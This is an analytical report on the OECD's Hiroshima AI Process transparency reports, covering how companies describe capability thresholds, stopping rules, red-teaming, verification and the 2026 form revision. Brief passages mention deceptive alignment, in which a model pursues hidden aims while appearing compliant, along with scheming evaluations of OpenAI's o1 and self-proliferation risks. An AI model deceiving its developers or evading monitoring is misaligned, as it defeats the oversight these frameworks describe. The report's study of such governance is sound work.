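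The reports ranged from 9 pages, by the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, to 60 pages, by Microsoft. In the list of reports that Bogen and colleagues compiled, half are 17 pages or shorter, and all nine Japanese reports have between 10 and 18 pages. Length is a poor guide to substance. TELUS Digital's report was the second longest, at 43 pages, although the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Anthropic's report had 10 pages, while Fayston Preparatory School's had 14.

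Seven of the 17 organisations on the task force that had advised on the form went on to complete it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI. Some of the other ten, such as a measurement laboratory or a safety non-profit, would have had little to report about developing AI systems. But Meta and Mistral AI, which both build large general-purpose models, did not complete it either.

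Of the nine companies that METR lists as having capability thresholds, five reported: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Magic, Meta, xAI and G42 did not. The OECD's rules excluded G42 because it is based in the United Arab Emirates, one of 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations could not report. The rules did not exclude Meta on those grounds, and its absence is a loss for readers because its policy contains one of the clearer stopping rules.

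### Thresholds that nobody asked for

Three of the four frontier developers that reported in April 2025 mentioned their frontier safety frameworks in answer to Question 1a, on types of risk, where a company was most likely to mention one. The table draws on their answers about identifying and managing risks.

| Company | Thresholds | Severe risks named | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rates models from low to critical risk; high and critical need further review and safeguards before deployment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Pauses development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk |
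| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels of capability | Chemical and biological attacks; cyberattacks; model autonomy | Does not deploy at High, or develop further at Critical, until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Google | "Critical Capability Levels", with a lower alert threshold | Self-proliferation; cyberattacks; persuasion; deceptive alignment | None described |
| Anthropic | None in the text | None in the text | None in the text |

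Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has the fullest answer. For weapons and cyberattacks, the company assesses whether a model would give an attacker "significant capability uplift", meaning substantially more ability than they would otherwise have. It also assesses advanced autonomy, which means completing expert-level tasks, including AI research, without human help. Microsoft's rule is to pause development as well as deployment until mitigations have caught up with the risk.

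OpenAI's *HAIP Transparency Report* (2025) combines two ways of classifying risk. One uses the High and Critical levels, which OpenAI had kept when it revised its Preparedness Framework that month. The other is an ordinary corporate scheme that rates risks as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. Unacceptable risks are those "above tolerance" and call for redesign, escalation or avoidance, but OpenAI does not state how much risk it tolerates. Marram, the invented company with the dangerous biology model, could copy the second scheme word for word without changing its practices, but to copy the first it would have to decide what counts as High.

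But OpenAI does not define High or Critical in its answer either. It says that a High model needs safeguards before release, but a reader has to open the Preparedness Framework to find out which models are High. Microsoft's phrase about uplift is slightly more specific, though it does not specify how much uplift is significant. An outsider would need each company's own framework as well as its HAIP report to recognise a breach.

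Google's *HAIP Transparency Report* (2025) explains better than the others how a threshold works in practice. A Critical Capability Level is a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google runs "early warning evaluations" with a lower alert threshold so that it can find out before a model reaches that level. As an invented example, suppose the dangerous level corresponds to a score of 80 on a hacking test, and models typically gain 15 points between rounds of tests. An alert at 60 would give Google time to prepare. If models began to gain 30 points between rounds, the margin would be too small, and Google writes that it may then test more often or move the alert.

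Google also has a set of levels for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to follow its developers' aims while pursuing others. The only response it describes is automated monitoring to detect and deal with deceptive behaviour, and it does not say what it would do if the monitoring failed.

Together, the three companies named several dangers that the G7 had listed and the OECD had left out of the form. Google's "self-proliferation" is close to the G7's entry on models that copy themselves, and Microsoft's list of weapons matches the G7's. Nobody mentioned a model's control of physical systems in answer to 1a. Google did not name biological or chemical weapons in its answers to 1a, 1b or 1c, though these are among the most common subjects of frontier frameworks.

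Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish frameworks by February 2025, two months before the HAIP reports were due, so they had recent text to draw on. The questionnaire should therefore not be credited with producing these answers. Its open question did allow companies to use that text, which is a point in the OECD's favour, but it also allowed Anthropic to omit it.

### Anthropic's ten pages

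Anthropic's *HAIP Transparency Report* (2025) refers the reader to another page in 36 of its 39 answers, which is surprising because Anthropic had published the first company framework of this kind. The answer to question 1a is a single sentence directing the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its voluntary commitments, and the answer to 1c is a similar sentence. The three answers that don't refer to another page are a "yes", an account of staff training and a description of how users learn that they are talking to an AI system.

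The omission of thresholds from the report is not evidence of Anthropic's practice at the time. The report refers readers to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained thresholds and restrictions on training and deployment. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since participants in the OECD's pilot had asked to be able to use links, and a reference to a detailed policy can be more useful than a loose paraphrase.

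Anthropic's report does not record what the company's policy was in April 2025, and the company replaced that policy ten months later. Microsoft's report includes its promise to pause in the text, so the promise will remain there even if Microsoft changes its framework.

Anthropic was an extreme case, but about a third of the 24 reports used links extensively, according to Bogen and colleagues, and large firms with many public documents relied on them most. Smaller organisations, which had less to link to, tended to answer directly, so some of the most closely scrutinised companies gave less detailed answers than little-known ones.

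### Amazon's narrower report

Amazon reported on 31 October, more than six months after the other four frontier developers. Its *HAIP Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company as both a developer and a deployer of AI, but covers only Nova, Amazon's own family of models. This scope makes sense for a company that uses AI across many of its businesses, and it makes the report's subject clear. But it also means that the 23 pages are mainly about Amazon as a developer, though many people will encounter its AI while shopping or using a service built on someone else's model.

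Microsoft instead covered its most capable models and described separate rules for applications, including "sensitive uses", which could affect someone's physical safety, human rights or opportunities in life. Teams must report these uses to a central office. The form allows either approach, so two companies of similar size could answer question 1a about quite different parts of their business.

### How the companies test their models

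In their answers to question 1c, on whether a system is fit to move beyond development, organisations said a lot about who tests the system but very little about what would count as failing.

OpenAI gives the most figures. Before it launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, looked for weaknesses in the model. Over several months, they had access to versions from different stages of training. OpenAI also names outside organisations that have tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, and METR tested how well the model could work autonomously and carry out AI research.

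These figures describe the effort that went into testing, not the results. A hundred testers might find nothing serious, or they might get dangerous instructions out of the model in an afternoon. OpenAI appropriately refers readers to its system cards for the findings, but does not explain in its answer which findings would have delayed a launch.

Google reports that its evaluations mostly cover known risks, while its red-teaming is also meant to find unknown ones. It also says that outside groups designed their own methods for testing Gemini 1.5, with some working full-time and others one or two days a week. The Code contains no guidance on how long outside testing should last, so details like these give other developers a point of comparison.

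At Microsoft, the teams that build lower-risk models and products usually test these themselves, while a central in-house AI Red Team, set up in 2018 and independent of the product teams, handles those designated as high risk. Microsoft also involves outside experts for the dangerous capabilities in its frontier framework.

Much of Microsoft's routine testing is automatic, and it works in three steps:

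1. An AI model plays a hostile user and holds conversations with the system under test.
2. A second model marks each conversation for harmful content, following instructions written by human experts.
3. Staff compare a sample of its marks with human ones, adjust the instructions, and use the marked conversations to measure how often the system misbehaves.

In answer to question 1c, none of the three companies gives an example of a model that failed. Google writes that testing before launch "helps inform launch decisions", and Microsoft writes that it reviews results as part of assessing readiness. Both statements would also be true of a company that always launched. In answer to question 2b, on how test results lead to action, OpenAI writes that evaluations can feed into deployment decisions and that it sets priorities partly by its risk thresholds. Google mostly repeats that its teams test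 rigorously.

Question 1e, on metrics and their caveats, got better answers, at least from Microsoft. The company acknowledges that valid methods of evaluating generative AI are still at an early stage, that many popular benchmarks translate poorly to real use, and that models handle more languages than the benchmarks cover. OpenAI warns that risk scores can go out of date as a system changes and that some harms are hard to quantify. Google describes its benchmarks without caveats.

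### Testing across the lifecycle

The OECD had dropped the Code's phrase about testing at "several checkpoints", but OpenAI used similar wording. Its answer to question 2a describes evaluations at "multiple checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle". OpenAI says it assesses likely hazards and sets safety objectives before development, tests repeatedly during development, and evaluates dangerous capabilities before deployment. After release, it watches for misuse and updates the evaluations as new kinds of misuse appear.

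Google's account focuses on how it releases products. Google tests a product internally, gives it to trusted outside testers, and then opens it to a small share of users before expanding further. It also staggers releases by country and language. If a safeguard fails among a few thousand users, Google can repair it before millions have access. This works well for harms that show up quickly among a small number of users, such as offensive answers. It is weaker protection against a rare catastrophe, because a single malicious user among those few thousand could cause one.

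In their answers to 2a, OpenAI and Google describe a lifecycle more clearly than the Code does. But their answers, like the Code, don't explain how to assess the danger of a model that only its developer's staff are using, a subject that became pressing for OpenAI the following year.

### Publishing the policy

In answer to question 4c, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all report that they publish their risk-management policies, but the most important policy is easier to find from some answers than from others.

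OpenAI lists its security and privacy policies, system cards, blog posts and work with standards bodies. It mentions the Preparedness Framework last, as an example of the policies it publishes "where feasible and appropriate". That wording is oddly cautious, because OpenAI had committed in Seoul to publish the framework, although the Seoul text also allows companies to withhold some details.

In its answer about publication, Google refers readers to its Transparency Center, its annual progress report and several blogs, but does not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. It does mention the framework in its answer to 4a, on governance.

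Anthropic often answers with references, which helps the reader here. Its whole reply to 4c is that the Responsible Scaling Policy is on the Transparency Hub, with a link to the document. Under 4b, it adds that all staff learn about the policy when they join, which readers could not have learned from the Code's general language about training.

Organisations said less in response to the second half of question 4a, on when and why policies change. OpenAI had just removed persuasion from its framework but did not explain the removal here, writing only that it "regularly iterates" on its policies. Its answer to a question about systemic risks does reflect the change. There it describes its ban on using ChatGPT for political campaigning and its work against covert influence operations, the kinds of measures it had planned to rely on instead. Google mentions that it recently updated its framework,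 and explains in another answer that it had consulted experts in industry, universities and government since the first version.

### Telecoms companies and small organisations

The Japanese telecoms groups NTT, KDDI and SoftBank filed reports of 12, 17 and 15 pages. According to Bogen and colleagues, telecoms operators and IT services firms commonly added AI to their existing risk management, including ethics committees, security procedures and legal reviews. These companies stressed the chain of command and compliance with national rules. They were methodical but paid little attention to the risks of frontier models.

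On governance, for example, Muneki Nemoto of NTT explains in the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) that the company has appointed "Co-Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers" whose duties include managing AI risk, and that it treats this as an area for collaboration rather than competition. This arrangement makes clear who is responsible, which is also an element of a frontier safety framework, but it does not specify how capable a model would have to be before those officers stopped a project.

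That may be sensible for a company that mainly uses AI to run networks and answer customers. Its most likely failures are a leak of call records or a chatbot that misleads people about their bills, and a committee that includes lawyers is well suited to handle both. A threshold for biological weapons risk would add nothing unless the company also trained very capable models.

Smaller developers had the opposite strengths. Many described in detail how they assessed and tested their systems but had little to report on governance, which is unsurprising in firms where the founder may also be responsible for safety and sales. Some wrote reports that resembled audits, citing many standards to show that they were more mature than their size suggested. Others mixed useful information with advertising.

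Data Privacy and AI, the consultancy with the shortest report, described how it advises clients. Its answers are therefore evidence of what it recommends, not of how it manages risks in its own systems. Several other organisations marked questions as not applicable or wrote only briefly about training, research and technical safeguards. A firm that builds on someone else's model often cannot know what data went into it, so its honest answer to a question about training data may be very short.

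Fayston Preparatory School is far from the kind of organisation the form was originally meant for. The OECD's scale classes it by number of staff as a medium-sized enterprise, like the Japanese AI firm ABEJA. A school can usefully report on how it protects pupils' data and teaches them about AI, both of which the Code covers. But question 1c, on whether a system is fit to leave development, is written for organisations that develop systems and can hold one back.

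### What the OECD found

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, written for the OECD, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the 20 reports available in September 2025. They compared what organisations had written under each of the form's seven subjects and presented the results as "preliminary insights". This method suits a first survey, but it covers only the practices that organisations chose to describe and cannot establish how common those practices are among companies that did not submit a report.

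The finding most relevant to frontier safety is that organisations developing highly capable models use capability thresholds to trigger extra safeguards. The OECD's summary of the paper lists this among approaches to identifying risk, along with red-teaming, AI-assisted testing and combining numerical measures with expert judgement. The answers from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft support the finding. But only four of the 20 organisations were on METR's list of companies with thresholds, and one of those four, Anthropic, described none in its own text. The finding therefore applies to only a handful of companies, which had set their thresholds before they saw the form. The summary also mentions only safeguards, although Microsoft and OpenAI also described when they would stop.

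The second main finding was that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, "particularly in assessing systemic and society-wide risks" (OECD, 2025). Smaller developers concentrated on specific risks, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). This is plausible, since a large company can afford a team to study election interference, and a firm with one product has good reason to study how that product can fail.

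What an organisation builds seems to matter at least as much as its size. NTT and SoftBank are both large, but Bogen and colleagues found that telecoms companies had little to say about frontier risks. Anthropic employs far fewer people than NTT, but it had a policy for models that could help to make weapons because it was training models that might one day do so.

The form does not define "systemic", which makes the answers even harder to compare. When asked about systemic risks, OpenAI wrote about child protection, elections, research on weapons risks and partnerships with governments. Google listed industry bodies it works with, which gives little idea of the risks it had in mind.

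Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish system cards and reports, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Action 5 of the Code allows this. A hospital that buys an AI system may therefore learn a good deal about the supplier's safeguards without its patients learning anything about them.

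## Can anyone check or compare the reports?

Nobody has the job of checking whether a HAIP report is true. Outsiders can test some claims, mainly those about documents a company has published, but most answers are too general to test or to compare with another company's. When researchers in Tokyo tried a method of scoring the reports, several participants objected strongly. Another team has scored the companies' own safety frameworks, which contain more definite commitments.

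### What the OECD checks

OECD staff confirm eligibility, completeness and working links. They can also ask for supporting information that stays private, which could let a company show them a test result too sensitive to publish. But they do not assess the substance of the answers, so it is unclear how they would use that information.

The OECD states in its register of reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what it publishes. Each reporting organisation is solely responsible for accuracy. If Marram, the invented company with the dangerous biology model, reported that outside experts attack every model for three months when they had only ten days, the OECD would publish the claim without checking it.

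Checking the substance of the reports would require access to models and internal records, and many companies might stay away from a voluntary scheme that demanded it. That is a fair reason for the OECD not to do the checking itself, but it leaves the substance unchecked.

### The HAIP Brand and the grounds for removal

Organisations that commit to the Code and report appear on a web page under the HAIP Brand, an emblem that the OECD describes as representing a commitment to "trustworthy practices". A customer could easily mistake it for a seal of quality, but under the OECD's rules it is not one.

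Under the OECD's terms, it may remove an organisation on any of four grounds:

- The organisation was not based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not reported for more than a year.
- It did not respond in time to a request for a further submission.
- It acted out of line with its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

Only the last ground concerns honesty. The terms do not specify who would investigate, how much evidence would be enough, or how an outsider could complain. They also measure an organisation's conduct against its own report, not the Code. A developer that truthfully reported that no outsider had ever tested its systems would depart from Action 1 without contradicting its report.

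This gives companies a mild incentive to be vague. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development of a model whose risks it could not sufficiently mitigate, so an employee who saw such work continue could cite that statement. If Marram reports only that a committee reviews test results, almost nothing it does afterwards could contradict its report.

### Late renewals

The one-year rule is easier to test, because the register records dates. By 30 November 2026, nine of the 25 first-round organisations had not filed a second report, and all nine were past the limit: ABEJA, ai21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake Research. Amazon was a month late and SoftBank more than seven months. According to the OECD's list, five of the nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had pledged in May to complete the new version of the form.

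Most of the organisations that renewed were also late. Fourteen of the 16 first reported by April 2025 and did not report again until June 2026 or later. On 29 May 2026, the day after version 2.0 opened, only five of the 25 had a report less than a year old.

Removing the other 20 would have been harsh, since the OECD was replacing the form and had asked for new reports by 1 September. This is a weaker reason to keep organisations that had still not reported by the end of November. Their old reports remain in the register, but it does not show whether any organisation has lost its place under the HAIP Brand.

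### How much the answers reveal

In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues published the broadest outside review of the first round, a joint project of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research and policy organisations. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed civil society groups, staff at major developers and deployers, and people who had helped design the framework.

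The survey is the weakest part because Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so the results can't represent everyone who might use the reports. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. That is a problem because the scheme relies on reputation, and a poor report does little harm to a company's reputation if hardly anyone reads it.

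Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, donate to Brookings. By the time the study came out, one of its authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business. Even so, the study is quite critical of large developers, whose answers were sometimes less detailed than those of little-known firms.

Even the fuller answers were mostly high-level and hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely included figures, such as error rates, that would show how well these worked. Most also did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. If Marram writes that it "has a programme of external testing", this might mean that outsiders have tested every model for three years, or that Marram has just signed its first testing contract.

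About a third of the reports referred back to earlier answers instead of answering each question separately, and some organisations gave links instead of answers. Links make a report harder to check, because an organisation attests that its answers are true when it submits them but can change a linked page later.

Outsiders can check some of the answers. In answer to question 3a, Anthropic reported that it publishes a system card, or an addendum to one, with every model release. Anyone can check this by comparing the company's releases with its system cards. The same report's statement that all staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy when they join is much harder to check, because the evidence is inside the company.

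Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, who did the review, when, and what they found. Readers would then know which claims rest only on the organisation's word. They also suggest more figures, a mix of structured and open questions, and tools for comparing organisations of similar size or type. Organisations could update their reports after a large jump in capability or a major incident instead of on a rigid schedule.

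*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, favours more standardised reporting, in which companies state which controls they use from a fixed catalogue and which risks each control addresses. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which has 72 subcategories of practice, could be a starting point. Readers could then see whether each company tests for a given risk without having to interpret prose reports. However, companies might tick boxes for controls that barely work.

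### Why participants objected to ranking

Ema and colleagues interviewed people from seven Japanese and four American organisations in April and May 2025. Each interview lasted about 30 to 45 minutes, and participants spoke anonymously and as individuals. Most of them attended a meeting at the University of Tokyo on 3 June, along with government officials and academics. There the researchers presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking, which drew the objections.

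One concern was that organisations differ too much to be ranked on a single scale. A telecoms company and a frontier AI developer have reason to write about different risks, so a ranking would depend largely on how those risks were weighted.

Ema and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. If a ranking rewarded the number of outside testers, for example, a company could raise its rank by hiring a hundred of them for an afternoon.

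According to the OECD's account of the first round, participants argued that ranking could penalise honesty and deter organisations from taking part. The concern about honesty is the most serious objection. A company that admits it has no outside testers would probably rank below one that conceals the same fact with a paragraph about "engaging with the expert community".

The interviewees had an interest in not being graded, and the interviews didn't include organisations that had declined to report. But their argument still holds, because a ranking of unchecked reports would partly measure how well companies write.

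The reports could still be checked without ranking the developers, just as financial auditors verify a company's accounts without ranking it against others. Ema and colleagues themselves call verification a "fundamental prerequisite", although they suggest that audits could take place outside the HAIP framework.

*Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, July 2025) proposes how to divide the work of keeping the reports accurate. Government AI safety institutes and international bodies would help companies write accurate reports. Public authorities and courts would act against unfair or deceptive practices, while journalists, academics, civil society and the market would expose false claims.

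The proposal is sensible, but it gives none of these bodies a specific duty to read the reports. Courts would also face the same problem as the OECD, because no one can prove a claim false unless it is fairly definite.

Salesforce, which has reported twice, is more optimistic about comparison. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a Salesforce employee argues that a common baseline lets regulators and companies compare practices, and that public reports move companies from "trust me" to "show me". Publication does make it easier to notice when a company contradicts itself, but without supporting evidence, readers still have to trust most of what a company writes about itself.

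### Scoring the companies' frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the policies of 12 companies. They worked at SaferAI, the non-profit that had sat on the OECD's task force. Their 65 criteria were based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and were divided among four areas of equal weight.

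For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. The team published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company or a critic can dispute any of them.

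The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion.

Suppose there are two companies and two criteria of equal weight. One company scores 90% and 10%, for an average of 50%. The other scores 10% and 50%, for an average of 30%. The peer ceiling is the average of the best score on each criterion, 90% and 50%, which is 70%, higher than either company's own average.

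| Area | What the criteria cover | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, unknown risks, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and the thresholds that follow from it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who oversees the decision, and what the company publishes | 20% | 75% |

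The gap between the median and the ceiling is the most useful result because it counters the complaint that the standard is unrealistic. A company could score three times the median using only commitments its competitors have already made. The gap is widest for governance, where a company can adopt a rival's arrangements without waiting for better science. Even the ceiling is low for risk analysis, which suggests nobody in the industry has a good method yet.

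The scores measure only whether a commitment appears in a framework, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it. A company could set its thresholds far too high and still score well for having them. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and three of the study's authors had helped develop the standard used for the scoring. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy.

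Some results support the objections from Tokyo. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 21%, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project counted, since theirs looked only at frameworks. Cohere explained why it did not cover nuclear risks or self-replication, but it scored no more than 10% for justifying its omissions. Its reasons may have been poor, but a company in that position might conclude that giving reasons had helped it little.

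Staying out of the HAIP framework does not spare large developers from being ranked. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed Meta fourth and Mistral last, although neither had filed a report in the OECD's first round. It also gave a failing grade to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The fear that a ranking would deter participation is therefore more convincing for small firms, which nobody would otherwise rank.

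### Applying one criterion to a HAIP report

One of the 65 criteria is that a company defines its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every kind of risk its framework covers. A company could express its tolerance as a number, such as an amount of economic damage for cyber risks or a number of deaths for biological risks, or it could describe a scenario. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining risk tolerances.

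An outsider could apply Stelling and colleagues' criterion to HAIP reports, which they did not grade, by looking at the answers to question 1a. That question asks how an organisation defines or classifies risks "such as unreasonable risks". If Marram answered that it would never release a model that could help a lone biology student grow a virus capable of killing a thousand people, that would be a usable limit for one kind of risk. With similar limits for cyberattacks and its other severe risks, Marram could score well.

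The real answers contain much less. OpenAI wrote about risks "above tolerance" without stating the tolerance. That would probably score 10%, the mark for a subject that a company barely acknowledges. Anthropic's one-sentence reference to its website would score 0% if judged only on the text in the report. A scorer who followed the link would be grading Anthropic's other documents rather than its HAIP report.

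An outsider could score the reports, but the scores would be hard to interpret. The form has no question about how much risk an organisation accepts, so a low score could mean that a company has set no limit, or only that it kept to the questions on the form. An omission from a safety framework is stronger evidence that a company has set no limit, because companies are supposed to set out their limits there, although some may do more in private than they publish.

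HAIP reports can be more useful on governance. Anthropic's answer about staff training, for example, also mentions regular updates on the Responsible Scaling Policy at company-wide meetings. Details like this are relevant to risk culture, one of Stelling and colleagues' governance criteria, but this one would earn no credit under their rules because they counted only what was in the framework.

### What organisations gained from reporting

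Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Companies can gain these benefits even if nobody outside checks the report. For example, a lawyer who asks an engineer how the company tests its models may discover that nobody has written the procedure down, and the company can then fix that.

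The evidence for this comes mostly from the participants themselves. Bogen and colleagues asked in their survey whether completing the form had helped change an organisation's policies, but did not publish a count of the answers. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had mainly rearranged information that was already public, which is less likely to have changed anything. Others had to gather new information and prepare new documents, and several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments involved.

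The open format also brought in organisations that had published little or nothing about how they manage AI risks. Only five of the 25 first-round organisations were among the 12 whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded. Most of the other 20 had no frontier safety framework to grade, so a vague HAIP report may have been the best public account of their risk management. A strict scoring system might have kept some of them away, and readers would have lost those accounts without learning anything more about the frontier developers, whose frameworks were already public.

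## What changed in the 2026 version of the reporting framework?

In version 2.0, which opened on 28 May 2026, the OECD added a question about thresholds for severe risks and named some of the dangers it had left out of version 1. It did not add a question about when a developer would stop. Most of the other changes are meant to help small firms and organisations that use AI without building it. The OECD asks them the question about thresholds as well as frontier developers.

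### One form for three roles

In March 2026 the OECD was inviting organisations to try the new version, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. After the launch, the OECD (2026) reported that participants came from seven countries.

The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, begins with the respondent's role. Model developers design and train models, application developers build products or services around them, and deployers put those products to use. If a hospital uses AI to draft discharge letters, one company may have trained the model and another may have built the letter-writing tool, while the hospital is the deployer. An organisation can select several roles. This should help companies that both build and use AI, some of which did not know which role to write about in the first round.

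Icons beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for, and the three roles have very similar sets of questions. Of the 31 numbered questions, 21 are recommended for all three roles. Model developers and application developers each have 30 questions, while deployers have 22. Only the question about the sources of training data is for model developers alone. OpenAI therefore gets almost the same form as a start-up that has built a customer-service tool on OpenAI's model.

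The new form has 31 questions, down from 39 in version 1, but it isn't obviously shorter because it also has 43 lettered follow-ups. Many of these apply only after a "yes", and tick-boxes save a lot of writing and make the answers easier to compare. The OECD explains that readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then read in the free text how they carry it out. Bogen and colleagues had recommended combining tick-boxes with free text in January. They had also wanted organisations to disclose which parts of a report an auditor had reviewed, but the OECD did not add a question about that.

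Small firms get some specific help. In the cybersecurity questions, an organisation can tick a box to show that it has delegated its responsibilities by contract to its model or computing supplier. This is an accurate answer for a three-person company that rents a model over the internet, because it has no weights to protect. But readers then have to look to the supplier for details, and the supplier may not have filed a report.

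Most questions are followed by a "Tools used / Metrics used" field, where organisations can select entries from the OECD's online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI or submit new ones. Naming a benchmark is more useful than writing a phrase like "industry-leading tests", because a reader can look up what the benchmark measures, but the organisation still doesn't have to give its score on the benchmark.

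Companies can also reuse work they have done for European regulators. The French AI safety organisation CeSIA compared the form with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions, or a little under half of the form, align strongly or partially.

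### The questions on risk, old and new

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | 1a: how the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | 1: tick-boxes, including one for capability thresholds that trigger safeguards |
| Thresholds for severe risks | No question | 1A: free text |
| Finding risks | 1b: free text | 2: seventeen practices to tick |
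| Decisions on release | 1c: how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development | 2.A: who decides on deployment, on what evidence, and with which approvals and safeguards |
| Risks across the lifecycle | 2a: free text | 7 and 7A: practices at each of six stages, how often the organisation reviews them and what triggers a review |
| Accountability | 4a: how risk management fits into governance | 21 and 21.A: which bodies advise, which decide and which are finally accountable |
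| Publishing the risk policy | 4c: whether and how the organisation communicates it | 15.A: one tick-box, with a request for links |
| Stopping development | No question | No question |

The OECD recommends every version 2.0 question in the table for all three roles.

The threshold box under question 1 gives examples of dangerous capabilities: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. This brings back weapons and cyberattacks from the G7's list, but only as examples in one box, so an organisation can still complete the form without mentioning them. Self-replicating models and the control of physical systems, also on the G7's list, are still missing.

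The OECD also changed the terms for some social risks. Version 1 mentioned bias, discrimination and disinformation, but none of these words appears in version 2.0, which refers instead to "fairness", "differential outcomes across user groups" and "information integrity". An organisation can still write about the same problems under the new labels, and it is unclear why the OECD changed them.

### Thresholds, with a way out

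In question 1A, organisations explain how they define the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", may count as unreasonable. The wording is close to the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The OECD cites Seoul in a footnote but uses the Code's word, "unreasonable", instead of "intolerable". Six participants in the 2024 pilot had asked for this kind of closer alignment with schemes like Seoul.

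The OECD adopted only half of the Seoul promise and left out the stopping rule. Under 1A, organisations may describe how their safeguards become stricter as a model becomes more capable. The OECD does not ask what they would do if no safeguard were good enough, or whether any of their models has crossed a threshold.

An organisation without formal thresholds can also avoid the question by describing its "policies, decision criteria, or governance processes" for severe risks. This option makes sense for a school, but the OECD did not limit it to small organisations or to deployers. Marram, the invented company whose model can help amateurs grow a dangerous virus, could write that a committee weighs the likelihood and severity of each risk.

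If Marram's answer describes only a committee, a reader can now reasonably conclude that Marram has no thresholds. The same answer would have been less informative in 2025, when the form had no question about thresholds.

The question can also work for organisations that will never train a model. The OECD accepts thresholds based on the severity of harm, including its scale and whether it can be reversed. The hospital with the discharge letters, for instance, could report that it would withdraw the tool if more than one letter in ten thousand left out a patient's drug allergy. An outsider with access to the letters could check whether the hospital had kept to that threshold.

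### Testing and the decision to deploy

Question 2.A is a clear improvement on the version 1 question about fitness for release. An organisation now has to describe who has authority to deploy a system, what evidence and criteria they require, who signs off and which safeguards must be in place. Marram would have to explain who can approve a release and whether that person needs to see the outside testers' findings. It would not have to give a pass mark or an example of a system that failed.

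The question covers only deployment, so a decision about training, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in 2026, would have no obvious place on the form. It is also unclear whether giving a model to the developer's own staff counts as deployment. The six lifecycle stages in question 7 run from planning and design to operation and monitoring, with no separate stage for internal use.

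The OECD replaced an open question about how organisations find risks with the list of seventeen practices. Some come from frontier testing, such as "model elicitation", which means drawing out what a model can really do. Organisations also report whether national AI safety or security institutes are involved. The list prevents a company from leaving out a practice just because nobody thought of it, but it also suggests the answers, whereas in version 1 a company had to bring up model elicitation by itself. A tick also doesn't show how much work was done, so Marram's ten days of outside testing would earn the same tick as three months.

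### Publishing a policy

Version 1 had a separate question on whether an organisation communicates its risk-management policies. Version 2.0 replaces it with one box in a list of what an organisation's public documents contain.

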